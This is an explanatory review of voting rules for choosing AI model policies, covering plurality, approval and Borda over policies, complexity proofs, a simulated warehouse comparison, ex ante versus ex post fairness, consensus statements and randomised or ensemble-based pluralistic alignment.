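Plurality, approval and Borda all work over an infinite set of policies, but they can choose very different policies. Plurality counts the people to whom a policy gives their highest possible return, approval counts those for whom it ranks above some threshold, and Borda adds up everyone's ranks. In a simulated comparison, approval and Borda treated people more equally than a rule that adds up raw rewards, although the test's design favoured approval and Borda.

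Jᵢ(π) is person i's expected return from policy π, rescaled so that their worst policy gives 0 and their best gives 1. The function Fᵢ converts this return into a volumetric rank. Alamdari and colleagues score policies as follows.

| Rule | Score of policy π |
|---|---|
| plurality | number of people with Jᵢ(π) = 1 |
| α-approval | number of people with Fᵢ(Jᵢ(π)) ≥ α |
| Borda | sum of Fᵢ(Jᵢ(π)) over all people |

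Under 90% approval (α = 0.9), a person approves the policies in their top tenth. Plurality is the case α = 1, and it doesn't require computing any volumes.

### The five voters again

In the example with three prompts, persons 1 to 3 want ABB, BAB and BBA, and persons 4 and 5 both want AAA. The rank a person gives a policy depends only on how many wanted answers they expect to get from it. The rank is 0 for none, 1/6 for one, 5/6 for two and 1 for all three.

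| Policy | Plurality votes | Approvals at 80% | Borda score | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 2 | 2 | 3 × 1/6 + 2 × 1 = 2.5 | 17% |
| AAB | 0 | 4 | 4 × 5/6 + 0 = 3.33 | 0% |
| ABB | 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 × 1/6 = 1.67 | 17% |
| BBB | 0 | 3 | 3 × 5/6 + 2 × 0 = 2.5 | 0% |
| coin flip at each prompt | 0 | 0 | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 50% |

Plurality chooses AAA. Borda chooses AAB, which ties with ABA and BAA, and no random policy scores higher. But AAB gives person 3 nothing, ABA gives person 2 nothing, and BAA gives person 1 nothing.

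This can happen under Borda because a person's rank follows an S-curve as they get more of the answers they want. The second wanted answer raises it by 67 percentage points, while the first and third raise it by only 17 each. With more prompts, the middle matters even more. If someone cares equally about 10,000 prompts, almost all of the rise happens as their share of wanted answers goes from 49% to 51%. Borda then does little more than count the people who get over half of what they want. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* uses this standard directly, counting a voter as supporting a policy if they agree with it on more than half the issues.

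The winner under approval depends on the threshold.

| Threshold α | Most approvals any policy can get | A policy that gets them |
|---|---|---|
| up to 50% | 5 | coin flip at each prompt |
| above 50%, up to 83% | 4 | AAB |
| above 83% | 2 | AAA |

The Borda result also depends on using volume. On an ordinary ballot that lists only the eight deterministic policies, a person ranks a policy above seven others if it gives all three answers they want, above four if it gives two, and above one if it gives only one. AAA then scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 7 = 17 and AAB scores 4 × 4 = 16, so AAA wins.

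Borda over policies also rewards some dishonest reports. Suppose person 3 claims to care only about the third prompt. Two policies then tie for the highest score. One always answers A to the first and third prompts and answers A to the second 20% of the time, and the other is the same with the first two prompts swapped. Person 3 gets 1.8 wanted answers under either policy. An honest report would lead to the three-way tie, which gives person 3 an average of 1.33 if a random draw settles it. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that no reasonable rule in their setting can prevent manipulation altogether. They add that cheating would be difficult if developers inferred rewards from behaviour, because a person would have to act out the false preference.

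### Why plurality is hard to compute

Counting votes is enough to find the plurality winner from a short list of candidates. Alamdari and colleagues prove that when the candidates are policies, even finding one with close to the highest number of votes can be computationally infeasible. Their proof uses the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a graph with no line joining any two of them.

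The proof turns the graph into an election. Each point becomes a person, and each line becomes a prompt with two possible answers, one for each of the two people it joins. A person gets a reward of 1 when the model gives their answer. A policy gives someone their highest possible return only if it always gives their answer to all their prompts, so two people who share a prompt can't both vote for the same policy. The voters for any policy therefore form an independent set. Conversely, for every independent set, there is a policy that gives all its members their highest possible return. This means the plurality winner's voters are a largest independent set, which solves the graph problem.

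Suppose five people sit in a circle and each disagrees with both neighbours about one prompt. No policy can get more than two votes, because any three of them include two neighbours who disagree.

Johan Håstad proved in 1999 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger share of a graph's maximum independent set than 1/√n, where n is the number of points in the graph. The same limit applies to maximizing plurality votes among n people. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the limit is close to 1/n, which is hardly better than the single vote guaranteed by choosing one person's favourite policy. The plurality result holds even in a simple setting where every prompt is equally common whatever the model does.

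### When approval becomes hard

Approval is easy for thresholds up to 1/e, or about 37%, because there is always a policy that everyone approves. At higher thresholds, the linear program from the previous section still finds such a policy if one exists. If none exists, the problem becomes difficult because someone has to choose which stakeholders to leave out.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that α-approval is NP-hard for any α above 7/8. They start from MAX-2SAT, a problem with a list of conditions such as "x or y", where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that as many conditions as possible hold. The reduction works as follows:

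1. Turn each variable into a prompt with the possible answers "true" and "false".
2. For each condition, create three people, one for each way to satisfy it. For "x or y", they want true and true, true and false, and false and true.
3. Let v be the sum of the probabilities of the two answers a person wants. For v of at least 1, their rank is 1 − (2 − v)²/2, which equals 7/8 at v = 1.5.
4. Anyone who approves at a threshold above 7/8 therefore has v above 1.5, so both their wanted answers have a probability above ½.

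Any two of the three people for a condition disagree about at least one prompt, so at most one of the three can approve a given policy. If one does, setting each variable to the policy's more likely answer satisfies the condition. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the condition gives one of the three everything they want. The highest number of approvals therefore equals the highest number of conditions that can hold at once.

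The proof does not cover thresholds between 1/e and 7/8, but closely related problems are hard. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) considers stakeholders who accept a lottery over options if its expected utility meets their own minimum standard. Linear programming can find a lottery that everyone accepts, if one exists, but finding the lottery that the most people accept is NP-hard even when all utilities are 0 or 1.

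*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version's rates are 1% and 2%. If two thirds of conversations go to the strict version, the overall rates are about 0.47% and 8.7%, which satisfies both a safety team that allows at most 0.5% harmful replies and a hospital that allows at most 9% refusals. If a regulator also limits harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version, but the hospital's limit allows at most 70%, so no split satisfies all three.

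Teh and Goldberg prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible number of rejections. Their proof uses two kinds of stakeholder, whose thresholds, measured by volume, are at ranks of about 63% and 74% when there are many options. Both thresholds are within the range that Alamdari and colleagues leave open, but the proof doesn't settle α-approval in that range, because α-approval uses the same α for everyone.

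### Letting a solver search

Alamdari and colleagues compute approval winners with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They first find vᵢ, the return that ranks at α for person i. Each person also gets a switch aᵢ, which is 1 if they approve and 0 if they don't. The solver then has to

maximise Σ aᵢ, subject to aᵢ × vᵢ ≤ ω · Rᵢ for every person i,

where ω is any point in the occupancy polytope and ω · Rᵢ is the person's rescaled return. If a switch is 1, the policy must give that person a return of at least vᵢ. If it is 0, the constraint only requires a return of at least 0, which every policy provides.

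The number of switches depends on the number of people, not the number of states. Ten people have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of switches, so a computer could solve a separate linear program for each. That is impossible for a million users, but developers could sample them. Teh and Goldberg prove that the sample size needed for a given accuracy depends on the number of options, not the number of people. In their simulations with 500 people and three options, the best lottery for a random sample of 120 had, on average, fewer than 10 more rejections than the best lottery for all 500. The sampling must be random, because always consulting the same people gives no guarantee for anyone else.

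*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) avoids switches by minimising how far a policy falls short of people's thresholds, measured as a distance within the polytope. This objective is convex on any bounded polytope, so it is much easier to minimise. Teh and Goldberg object that a policy with a small total shortfall can still fall just short of many people's thresholds.

Borda needs more switches. The program divides returns into steps of size ε and gives each person a switch aᵢₖ for every level kε. The solver has to

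maximise Σ aᵢₖ × [Fᵢ(kε) − Fᵢ((k − 1)ε)], subject to aᵢₖ × kε ≤ ω · Rᵢ for every i and k.

With steps of 0.1, a return of 0.73 allows the first seven switches to be 1, and their contributions add up to Fᵢ(0.7). The program thus rounds every return down to the nearest step. Alamdari and colleagues note that the result is at least as good as the best total of rounded scores but may be far from the true maximum. Coarse steps are especially inaccurate where ranks rise steeply. For the person with 10,000 equally important prompts, a return of 0.52 ranks at almost 100%, but the program would count it as 0.5, which ranks at 50%.

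### When Borda is easy

The Borda winner can be found without switches if it gives every stakeholder at least the return at which their density peaks. Each Fᵢ is concave above that peak, so the task is to maximise a concave function over a convex set, which standard methods can do efficiently.

This shortcut fails for the five voters. Their densities all peak at 1.5 wanted answers, and the coin flips are the only policy that gives everyone that many. The shortcut would therefore return the coin flips, which have a Borda score of 2.5, and miss AAB, which scores 3.33.

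Nobody knows whether Borda over policies is NP-hard in general. Alamdari and colleagues suspect it is, because maximising a sum of S-shaped functions over a convex set is NP-hard.

They do prove a link to quantile fairness, which requires a minimum rank for every person. With n people, no Borda score can exceed n, because no rank exceeds 1. If a policy gives everyone a rank of at least q, its score is at least qn, and so at least a fraction q of the best possible score. The coin flips have q = 50% and achieve 2.5/3.33 = 75% of the best possible score.

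Since a policy with a lowest rank q of at least 1/e always exists, maximising the lowest rank guarantees at least 37% of the best Borda score. This guarantee is weak, because a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope has an average rank of exactly 50% for each person, so its expected Borda score is n/2, at least half the maximum. Maximising the Borda score doesn't guarantee a lowest rank above 0 either, since AAB has the highest Borda score and a lowest rank of 0.

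### Five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues compared six rules in a simulation inspired by food inspection and pest control. Each of five warehouses is in a normal, risky or incident stage, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step, the planner can monitor one warehouse or none, so there are six actions. Monitoring returns a warehouse to normal. Without monitoring, a normal warehouse may become risky and a risky one may have an incident, with probabilities drawn between 0.5 and 0.8.

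Each person has a list of warehouses they care about. They lose 1 unit whenever the planner monitors anything, and they lose more for every unmonitored incident at a warehouse on their list. This larger loss is a base amount between 100 and 250, which depends on the warehouse, multiplied by a personal scale that runs from 0.25 to the number of people. One person's scale can therefore be up to 20 times another's in a group of five and up to 40 times in a group of ten.

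One scenario had five people, each with a different warehouse, and the other had ten people with random lists. The experiments covered ten instances of each scenario and used 500,000 random policies per instance to estimate ranks. Every rule took less than ten minutes to compute.

The results use returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index is 0 when everyone gets the same return and rises with inequality. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of people's returns, so it is low if anyone gets almost nothing.

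| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilitarian (highest total return) | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| egalitarian (worst-off person first) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
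| max-quantile (highest lowest rank) | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Max-quantile had the lowest inequality in both scenarios, but with five people its lead over Borda was only about 0.004, and both scores have standard errors of about 0.002. With ten people, it had the lowest Nash welfare of the four rules that use ranks, about 5% below Borda. This ordering is uncertain because the standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03, but the results give no reason to prefer max-quantile on both measures. Alamdari and colleagues also report, without giving numbers, that plurality ignored almost everyone and gave one randomly selected person their best policy.

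### A test that favoured ranks

The large gap between the rank-based rules and the other two is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the researchers deliberately gave people different reward scales, ran the utilitarian and egalitarian rules on the raw rewards, and judged the results on rescaled returns. With raw rewards, the egalitarian rule mostly helps whoever has the largest penalties, because that person appears to be the worst off. This probably explains why it did worse than the utilitarian rule on both measures with ten people.

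A fairer test would also run both rules on the rescaled returns. By definition, the egalitarian rule would then give the worst-off person at least as high a rescaled return as any other rule. The test could also include the policy with the highest Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's rescaled returns. Doubling one person's returns doubles this product for every policy, so the same policy still wins. Finding that policy is also a convex problem and doesn't require estimating volumes. It would have come first in both Nash welfare columns. Rank-based rules are therefore not the only ones unaffected by reward scales, though they may still be preferable for other reasons.

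Many policies can tie on approvals, and the researchers broke ties by the highest total of raw rewards, so the arbitrary reward scales affected the approval results too. A lower threshold leaves more room for this effect, which may be why 80% approval gave less equal outcomes than 90% approval.

The researchers computed the Borda results with the convex shortcut. They checked that some policy gave everyone at least their peak return, then solved a linear program that approximated the concave part of each curve. The five voters pass this check, but their Borda winner leaves someone with nothing. If the program kept everyone above their peak, as the shortcut requires, that constraint produced some of the equality in the Borda row, and the true Borda winner could distribute returns less equally.

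### Beyond one small simulation

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the warehouse comparison, and a single simulated environment with no real people is weak evidence for choosing between voting rules. Size is one obstacle to wider tests, because the linear programs need a variable for every state-action pair. The warehouse environment needs 243 × 6 = 1,458 variables, but a version with twenty warehouses would have about 3.5 billion states. Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of people, states and actions would require better algorithms.

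*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, Papernotes' summary of a later paper that builds on this work, makes a similar criticism. It adds that the method needs the full table of transition probabilities, which is infeasible in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks handle very large state spaces. It also notes that estimating the ranks requires policies sampled uniformly from the occupancy polytope.

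Other recent work applies fairness to whole policies without using volumes. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a statement as choosing a series of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. It evaluates a deterministic policy by the utility of the worst-off person.

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) tested their method on transport planning for Xi'an and Amsterdam, a much larger and more realistic problem than the warehouses, and it outperformed common alternatives. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if it gives at least as much total return to the worst-off person, to the two worst-off people, and so on up to the whole group, and more in at least one of these cases. But the method adds up different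 people's returns, so they must be on a common scale, which voting over policies is meant to avoid.

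## Is a policy that is fair on average also fair in each answer?

No, a policy can treat everyone equally on average while each of its answers pleases only some people. If three people each want a different response to one prompt, the policy (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) gives them all the same expected return, but any answer it gives is worth nothing to two of them. The policy is fair ex ante (before the model randomly chooses an answer) but not ex post (once people see the answer).

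Volumetric ranks, quantile fairness over the polytope and the proportional veto core depend only on expected returns, so they are all ex ante standards. Whether they are enough depends on whether having had a chance of a good answer is worth anything to someone who didn't get one.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published an influential argument for adding up utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences over risky prospects follow expected utility theory, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

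In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected that this leaves out fairness. Suppose one policy always gives the answer that person 1 wants, which is worth 1 to person 1 and nothing to person 2. Another policy flips a coin to decide whom to please. Expected utilities add up to 1 either way, so Harsanyi's rule with equal weights ranks the two policies equally. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives both people a chance. He therefore denied that society should follow expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either.

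One reply to Diamond is that the coin flip changes nothing important, because one person still ends up with what they want and the other with nothing. Another is that a planner who agrees with Diamond could never stop flipping. Once person 1 wins the flip, pleasing person 1 for certain again looks worse than a new flip. Diamond's defenders answer that the past matters, since person 2 has now had a fair chance. Repeated flips are a practical problem for chatbots, because a user who dislikes a random answer can ask again until a better one comes up.

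The philosopher John Broome instead held that unfair treatment is itself a harm and so belongs in the description of the outcome. Losing a fair draw is then a different outcome from never having had a chance, and expected utility theory can allow for the difference. Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* explains the underlying theory of fairness, on which people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. If a good can't be divided, a lottery with chances in the same proportions is a substitute.

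In Diamond's example, all the possible results are equally unequal, so flipping the coin doesn't make the result any more unequal. Deciding whether to flip a coin is harder when a compromise is available.

### Expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns

Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate reward for each goal or person, and it has a formal version of the same distinction. Let G be the list of people's returns in one run and W a welfare function that turns the list into one number. A developer can maximise either

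W(E[G]), the welfare of expected returns, or E[W(G)], the expected welfare.

Fairness on average is an ex ante standard, and fairness in each answer is an ex post one. They agree if W is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can rank policies differently.

Suppose a blunt answer is worth 9 to person 1 and 1 to person 2, a gentle answer is worth 1 to person 1 and 9 to person 2, and a balanced answer is worth 4 to each. The table compares the balanced answer with a coin flip between the blunt and gentle answers. Nash welfare is again the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their values.

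| Welfare function | Coin flip, W(E[G]) | Coin flip, E[W(G)] | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Nash welfare | √(5 × 5) = 5 | √(9 × 1) = 3 | 4 |
| worst-off person | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Under Nash welfare, the coin flip wins if we take each person's expected value before applying the welfare function, and the balanced answer wins if we apply the function to each answer before taking the expectation. The two orders give different winners whenever the balanced answer is worth between 3 and 5 to each person. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) treats the three welfare functions as members of one family, with a parameter p that ranges from 1 (the average) through 0 (Nash welfare) to minus infinity (the worst-off person).

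Expected welfare is an average over the answers a policy might give, so at a single prompt, choosing at random among answers can't score higher than always giving the best one. It can score higher only when welfare is calculated from expected returns. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an extreme example in which two objectives are multiplied together. One policy's expected return is 50% higher than its rival's on both objectives, but the product of its returns is zero in every run.

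Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chose to maximise expected welfare so that a policy that was unfair in every run wouldn't count as fair. Developers can efficiently find the policy whose expected returns have the highest Nash welfare, but Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare unless P = NP. In their proof, each state is an item and each action gives it to one person. A policy can divide an item ex ante by giving each person a chance of getting it, but ex post one person gets the whole item. The best policy may also need memory. For example, an assistant that buys dessert for a household should take into account whose favourite it bought last week.

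### One answer or many

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that whether to average returns before or after computing welfare depends on how many runs people experience. A company that processes many videos a day cares about its average costs and delays, so the welfare of expected returns makes sense. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about how it turns out, so expected welfare is more suitable.

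The coin-flip example moves from one case to the other if the model flips a new coin for each prompt and the same two people average their rewards over all the prompts they share.

| Number of prompts | Expected Nash welfare of the coin flips | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 4 |
| 100 | 4.98 | 4 |

With two prompts, half the time each person gets their way once, so both average 5. The other half of the time, one person gets their way both times, and Nash welfare is 3. With more prompts, lopsided results become rare, and expected welfare approaches the welfare of expected returns.

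Fairness on average is enough only if good answers make up for bad ones. Mertens and colleagues give the example of workers exposed to toxic substances. A large dose in one day, a high total over a month and a moderate average over years cause different kinds of harm, so a responsible employer has to limit all three at once. They argue that existing methods each deal with only one timescale. A chatbot's dangerous medical answer resembles the large single dose, because many good answers about other things, such as recipes, don't offset the harm.

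### Writing a statement one token at a time

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, by Carter Blair and Kate Larson, applies both standards to a group that wants a joint statement. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the statement is complete when the model chooses to stop. A base model proposes a few tokens at each step, so the possible statements form a tree.

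A language model given a person's opinion represents that person. For lotteries over statements, a person's utility from a statement is the probability that their model would write exactly that text, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

Blair and Larson look for a lottery in the ex ante core. With n people, a group S blocks a lottery p if there is another lottery p′ such that

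(|S|/n) × Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every member i, with a strict inequality for at least one.

Here Uᵢ is person i's expected utility. The group controls a share of the probability equal to its share of the people, and the definition assigns the group's members zero utility from the rest. The core contains every lottery that no group blocks.

In the earlier example, each person alone controls half the probability and can get ½ × 9 = 4.5 by assigning it to their favourite answer. The balanced answer gives them only 4, so it is outside the core. The coin flip gives each person 5 and is in the core. The ex ante core can therefore exclude a compromise that has higher Nash welfare than every answer the lottery might produce.

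The lottery that maximises the Nash welfare of expected utilities is always in the core. Blair and Larson cite earlier work for this, and the proof is short if everyone's utility is positive:

1. Let p* maximise Σ log Uᵢ(p), which is the same as maximising the product. Moving a little probability from p* to any lottery p′ can't increase this sum, so Σ [Uᵢ(p′) − Uᵢ(p*)]/Uᵢ(p*) ≤ 0.
2. Rearranging gives Σ Uᵢ(p′)/Uᵢ(p*) ≤ n.
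3. If a group S blocked p* with p′, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be higher. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which contradicts step 2 because the other ratios can't be negative.

To turn the lottery into a policy, the model samples each next token with its probability under the lottery, given the text so far. If statements that start with "Taxes" have a total probability of 0.8 and those that start with "Taxes should" have 0.6, then "should" follows "Taxes" with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

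Blair and Larson tested this on a tree with three tokens at each of four steps, which gives 81 statements. They simulated people with random preferences and varied how strongly each person favoured some tokens over others. For every group, they used a linear program to find the largest factor by which the group could raise all its members' utilities with its own share of the probability. A group can block if this factor is above 1.

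The factor for the Nash policy stayed at 1 however polarised the preferences were. A uniform lottery over all statements became steadily easier to block as polarisation increased, and the single statement with the highest total utility became very easy to block. These results agree with the theorem, but the preferences weren't real people's opinions.

The method has to list every possible statement. With only two options per token, there are about 10¹⁵ possible fifty-token statements. Grouping tokens into larger blocks shortens the list, but then the guarantee covers only the statements that remain. Blair and Larson prove that the loss of Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the missing statements may be the ones that everybody values.

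The choice of utility also favours lotteries over compromises. Suppose two people each have a model that would write that person's favourite statement with probability 1%, a compromise with probability 0.1%, and the other person's favourite almost never. The compromise then counts as only a tenth as good as the favourite, so a coin flip between the two favourites gives each person five times the expected utility of the compromise. Yet both people might find the compromise nearly as good as their favourite.

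### Choosing a single statement

When a group needs one statement, Blair and Larson search for the text that is best for the least satisfied person instead of using the core. For each person, they add up the logarithms of the token probabilities, and they maximise the lowest total. One search method looks a few tokens ahead at each step, and the other, beam search, keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial statements. Looking ahead matters because a model that picks the most agreeable next token may produce vague text, and a controversial opening can become acceptable once it is qualified.

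The comparison of methods covered three issues from data for the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and has participants critique and vote on them. The measure was perplexity for the worst-off person, where lower is better. A perplexity of 2.87 means this person's model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1/2.87, or 35%.

| Method | Average perplexity for the worst-off person |
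|---|---|
| beam search | 2.87 |
| looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

Beam search has an advantage here because it optimises the measure the test uses. A different model wrote the original Habermas Machine statements, which may explain their poor score. It is also unclear how well the measure reflects human opinion. In a separate test with 42 people's views on abortion, the models' scores correlated only weakly with their own ratings, although the correlation improved when the models had more of each person's opinion. Blair and Larson recommend treating the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

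### Probabilities in proportion to support

Other proposals randomise the answers to ordinary prompts. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start with a population where a slight majority prefers one of two responses. Both RLHF and Nash learning then always give that response, and a tiny change in opinion reverses the result.

The main axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires that each response's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. With α = 1, the probabilities match those shares exactly. Picking a random person and giving their favourite response achieves this, but developers usually have only pairwise comparisons, which can't be used to determine how many people rank each response first. If half the population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every head-to-head vote is a tie. The same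 is true if half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b, but response a is the favourite of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of voters who like a response best. Those voters choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its worst head-to-head result. The rule makes each response's probability proportional to this worst result. For the 23 voters in the first section, it gives the following probabilities.

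| Response | Share who rank it first | Worst head-to-head result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 35% against C | 28% |
| B | 39% | 48% against A | 38% |
| C | 26% | 43% against B | 34% |

A does worst relative to its support and still gets 79% of its share, so α is 0.79. The maximal lottery gives C only 9%, which is about a third of its share.

The rule also limits manipulation, since a response's supporters can't misreport their way to a probability above (1 + w)/2 for it, where w is their share of the population. This limit is loose, as it would allow a group of 20% to raise the probability of its response to 60%. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can satisfy their proportionality axiom and always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. A parameter β lets developers move gradually from proportional probabilities towards a rule that does choose the Condorcet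 winner.

On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and Nash learning each beat a random recommendation about 77% to 78% of the time, but some films that people ranked first had no chance of being chosen. The proportional rule won only 60% of the time, with an α of 0.49.

The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to name a colour, using comparisons from 1,000 simulated people, and α was only 0.09. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, had an α of zero, but its model won 86% of comparisons with the original model, while theirs won 62%. On a more general set of prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating the raters, their method had an α of 0.14 against 0.13 for the standard method when raters disagreed about expertise, and 0.50 against 0.38 when they disagreed about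 style.

### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of weighted reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the models that score one higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, models with 70% of the weight should score the blunt answer higher. The method doesn't require knowing which rater gave which judgement or sorting raters into groups.

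Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt, but a small ensemble can come close. If an ensemble copies the preferences of k randomly chosen raters, its expected squared error on each pair of responses is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 raters therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

Halpern and colleagues train the reward models one at a time, each on the errors that the previous ones leave. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models were better calibrated than any single deterministic reward model could be, and the gains tapered off at around six models. A single deterministic model is easy to beat where raters disagree, because it in effect predicts that everyone prefers the same response.

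Developers then train a separate policy for each reward model. The system can show users several answers, merge them into one, choose the policy that best fits a user's stated preference, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. If the system keeps the policy it draws for a whole conversation, its answers can be more consistent than under the rule of Kim and colleagues, which randomises each answer separately. The user won't get a blunt answer followed by a gentle one.

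However, pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee proportional answers. In the example where every vote is a tie, an ensemble with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a is perfectly calibrated, and so is one with b, a, c and c, a, b. If each policy gives its top-ranked response, the first ensemble never gives b and the second never gives a. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine which of three or more responses people like best.

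### When should a chatbot randomise?

The case for randomising is strongest when people use a system repeatedly and many answers are acceptable. A large minority then gets the answers it prefers some of the time, without the bargaining across prompts described in earlier sections. The survey by Halpern and colleagues adds that training tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few high-reward responses, which researchers call preference collapse. Drawing from several policies preserves more variety, which is especially useful for creative work.

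Some answers are unacceptable at any frequency. If 2% of raters prefer an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, a model that matches their preferences exactly will recommend it 20,000 times in a million answers. The ensemble method can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. But because this filter only detects unusual opinions, it would keep a reward model that is ordinary on everything except one dangerous prompt, and it might remove one that represents a harmless minority taste. The ensemble's designers say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues. Developers should therefore rule out unacceptable answers before they randomise among the rest.

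A lottery is also a poor substitute for asking people what they want. Most chatbot answers go to one person, and giving someone who wants a blunt answer a gentle one half the time doesn't benefit anyone else. Even when a user's preference is unknown, giving each answer as often as people prefer it satisfies fewer people on average than always giving the one most people prefer, as in the earlier example of the friends and the cinema. Lotteries make more sense when people have to share the result, as with a group statement.

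When people do share an answer, a good compromise may be better than a lottery, but developers need suitable data to find one. In the survey's example, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Nash welfare favours the first, but if each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opinions. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough. Reward models already tend to favour compromises because the Borda score rewards broadly acceptable responses, although critics object that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

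If developers randomise, they must also decide whether to draw a policy for each answer, for each conversation or once a year for everybody. Expected returns are the same in each case, so all three are equally fair by ex ante standards. But a yearly draw could leave a group with nothing it wants for twelve months, while a new draw for each answer makes the chatbot inconsistent. Drawing once per conversation seems a sensible compromise, since each conversation stays coherent and regular users still get a mixture of policies over time.

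## Can whole-policy voting be carried out for a language model?

Whole-policy voting is possible for a language model only in a reduced form. People could vote on a few trained models, on mixtures of those models, or on written rules, but not on every policy a model could have. Most of the methods needed already exist, though researchers have tested them mainly on small problems and simulated people.

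### Asking a few people about a few prompts

Developers can ask only some of their users about only some prompts. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, studies what we can learn from such a sample. Each data point is a random person's preference on a random issue (for a chatbot, a prompt), and important issues are drawn more often. A voting rule then uses the data to choose a complete policy from a limited set, such as the policies that a particular neural network can represent.

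Suppose each prompt has two possible answers. Qiu scores a policy by its agreement rate, which is the chance that a random person wants the policy's answer to a random prompt. The rule picks the policy with the highest agreement rate in the sample. If the set of policies is very large, one of them may match the sample by luck. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's rate in the sample is within ε of its true rate if the number of data points is at least

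(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant and V is the VC dimension of the set of policies, the largest number of prompts for which the set contains every combination of answers. V is 1 if the model must be blunt everywhere or gentle everywhere, and 20 if it can answer 20 prompts independently. The chosen policy's true agreement rate is then at most 2ε below the best in the set.

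Qiu doesn't give a value for c, but a simpler bound gives a rough sample size. For a list of M policies, ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²) data points are enough. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,900 data points for choosing among five trained models, and about 9,800 for choosing among the roughly one million deterministic policies for 20 prompts with two possible answers each.

However, a whole-policy vote needs more than one answer per person. In the example with five voters and three prompts, 60% of people want A at each prompt. The same would be true if three people wanted AAA and two wanted BBB. The two populations look identical if each person answers only one prompt, but BBB beats AAA by 3 to 2 in the original example and loses by 3 to 2 in the second population.

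Developers therefore have to ask each person about several prompts. Suppose someone cares equally about all prompts and prefers policy P's answer to policy Q's on 60% of the prompts where they differ. Asking about one of these prompts at random correctly identifies P as the policy they prefer overall 60% of the time. Taking the majority of their choices does so about 85% of the time with 25 prompts and about 98% of the time with 101.

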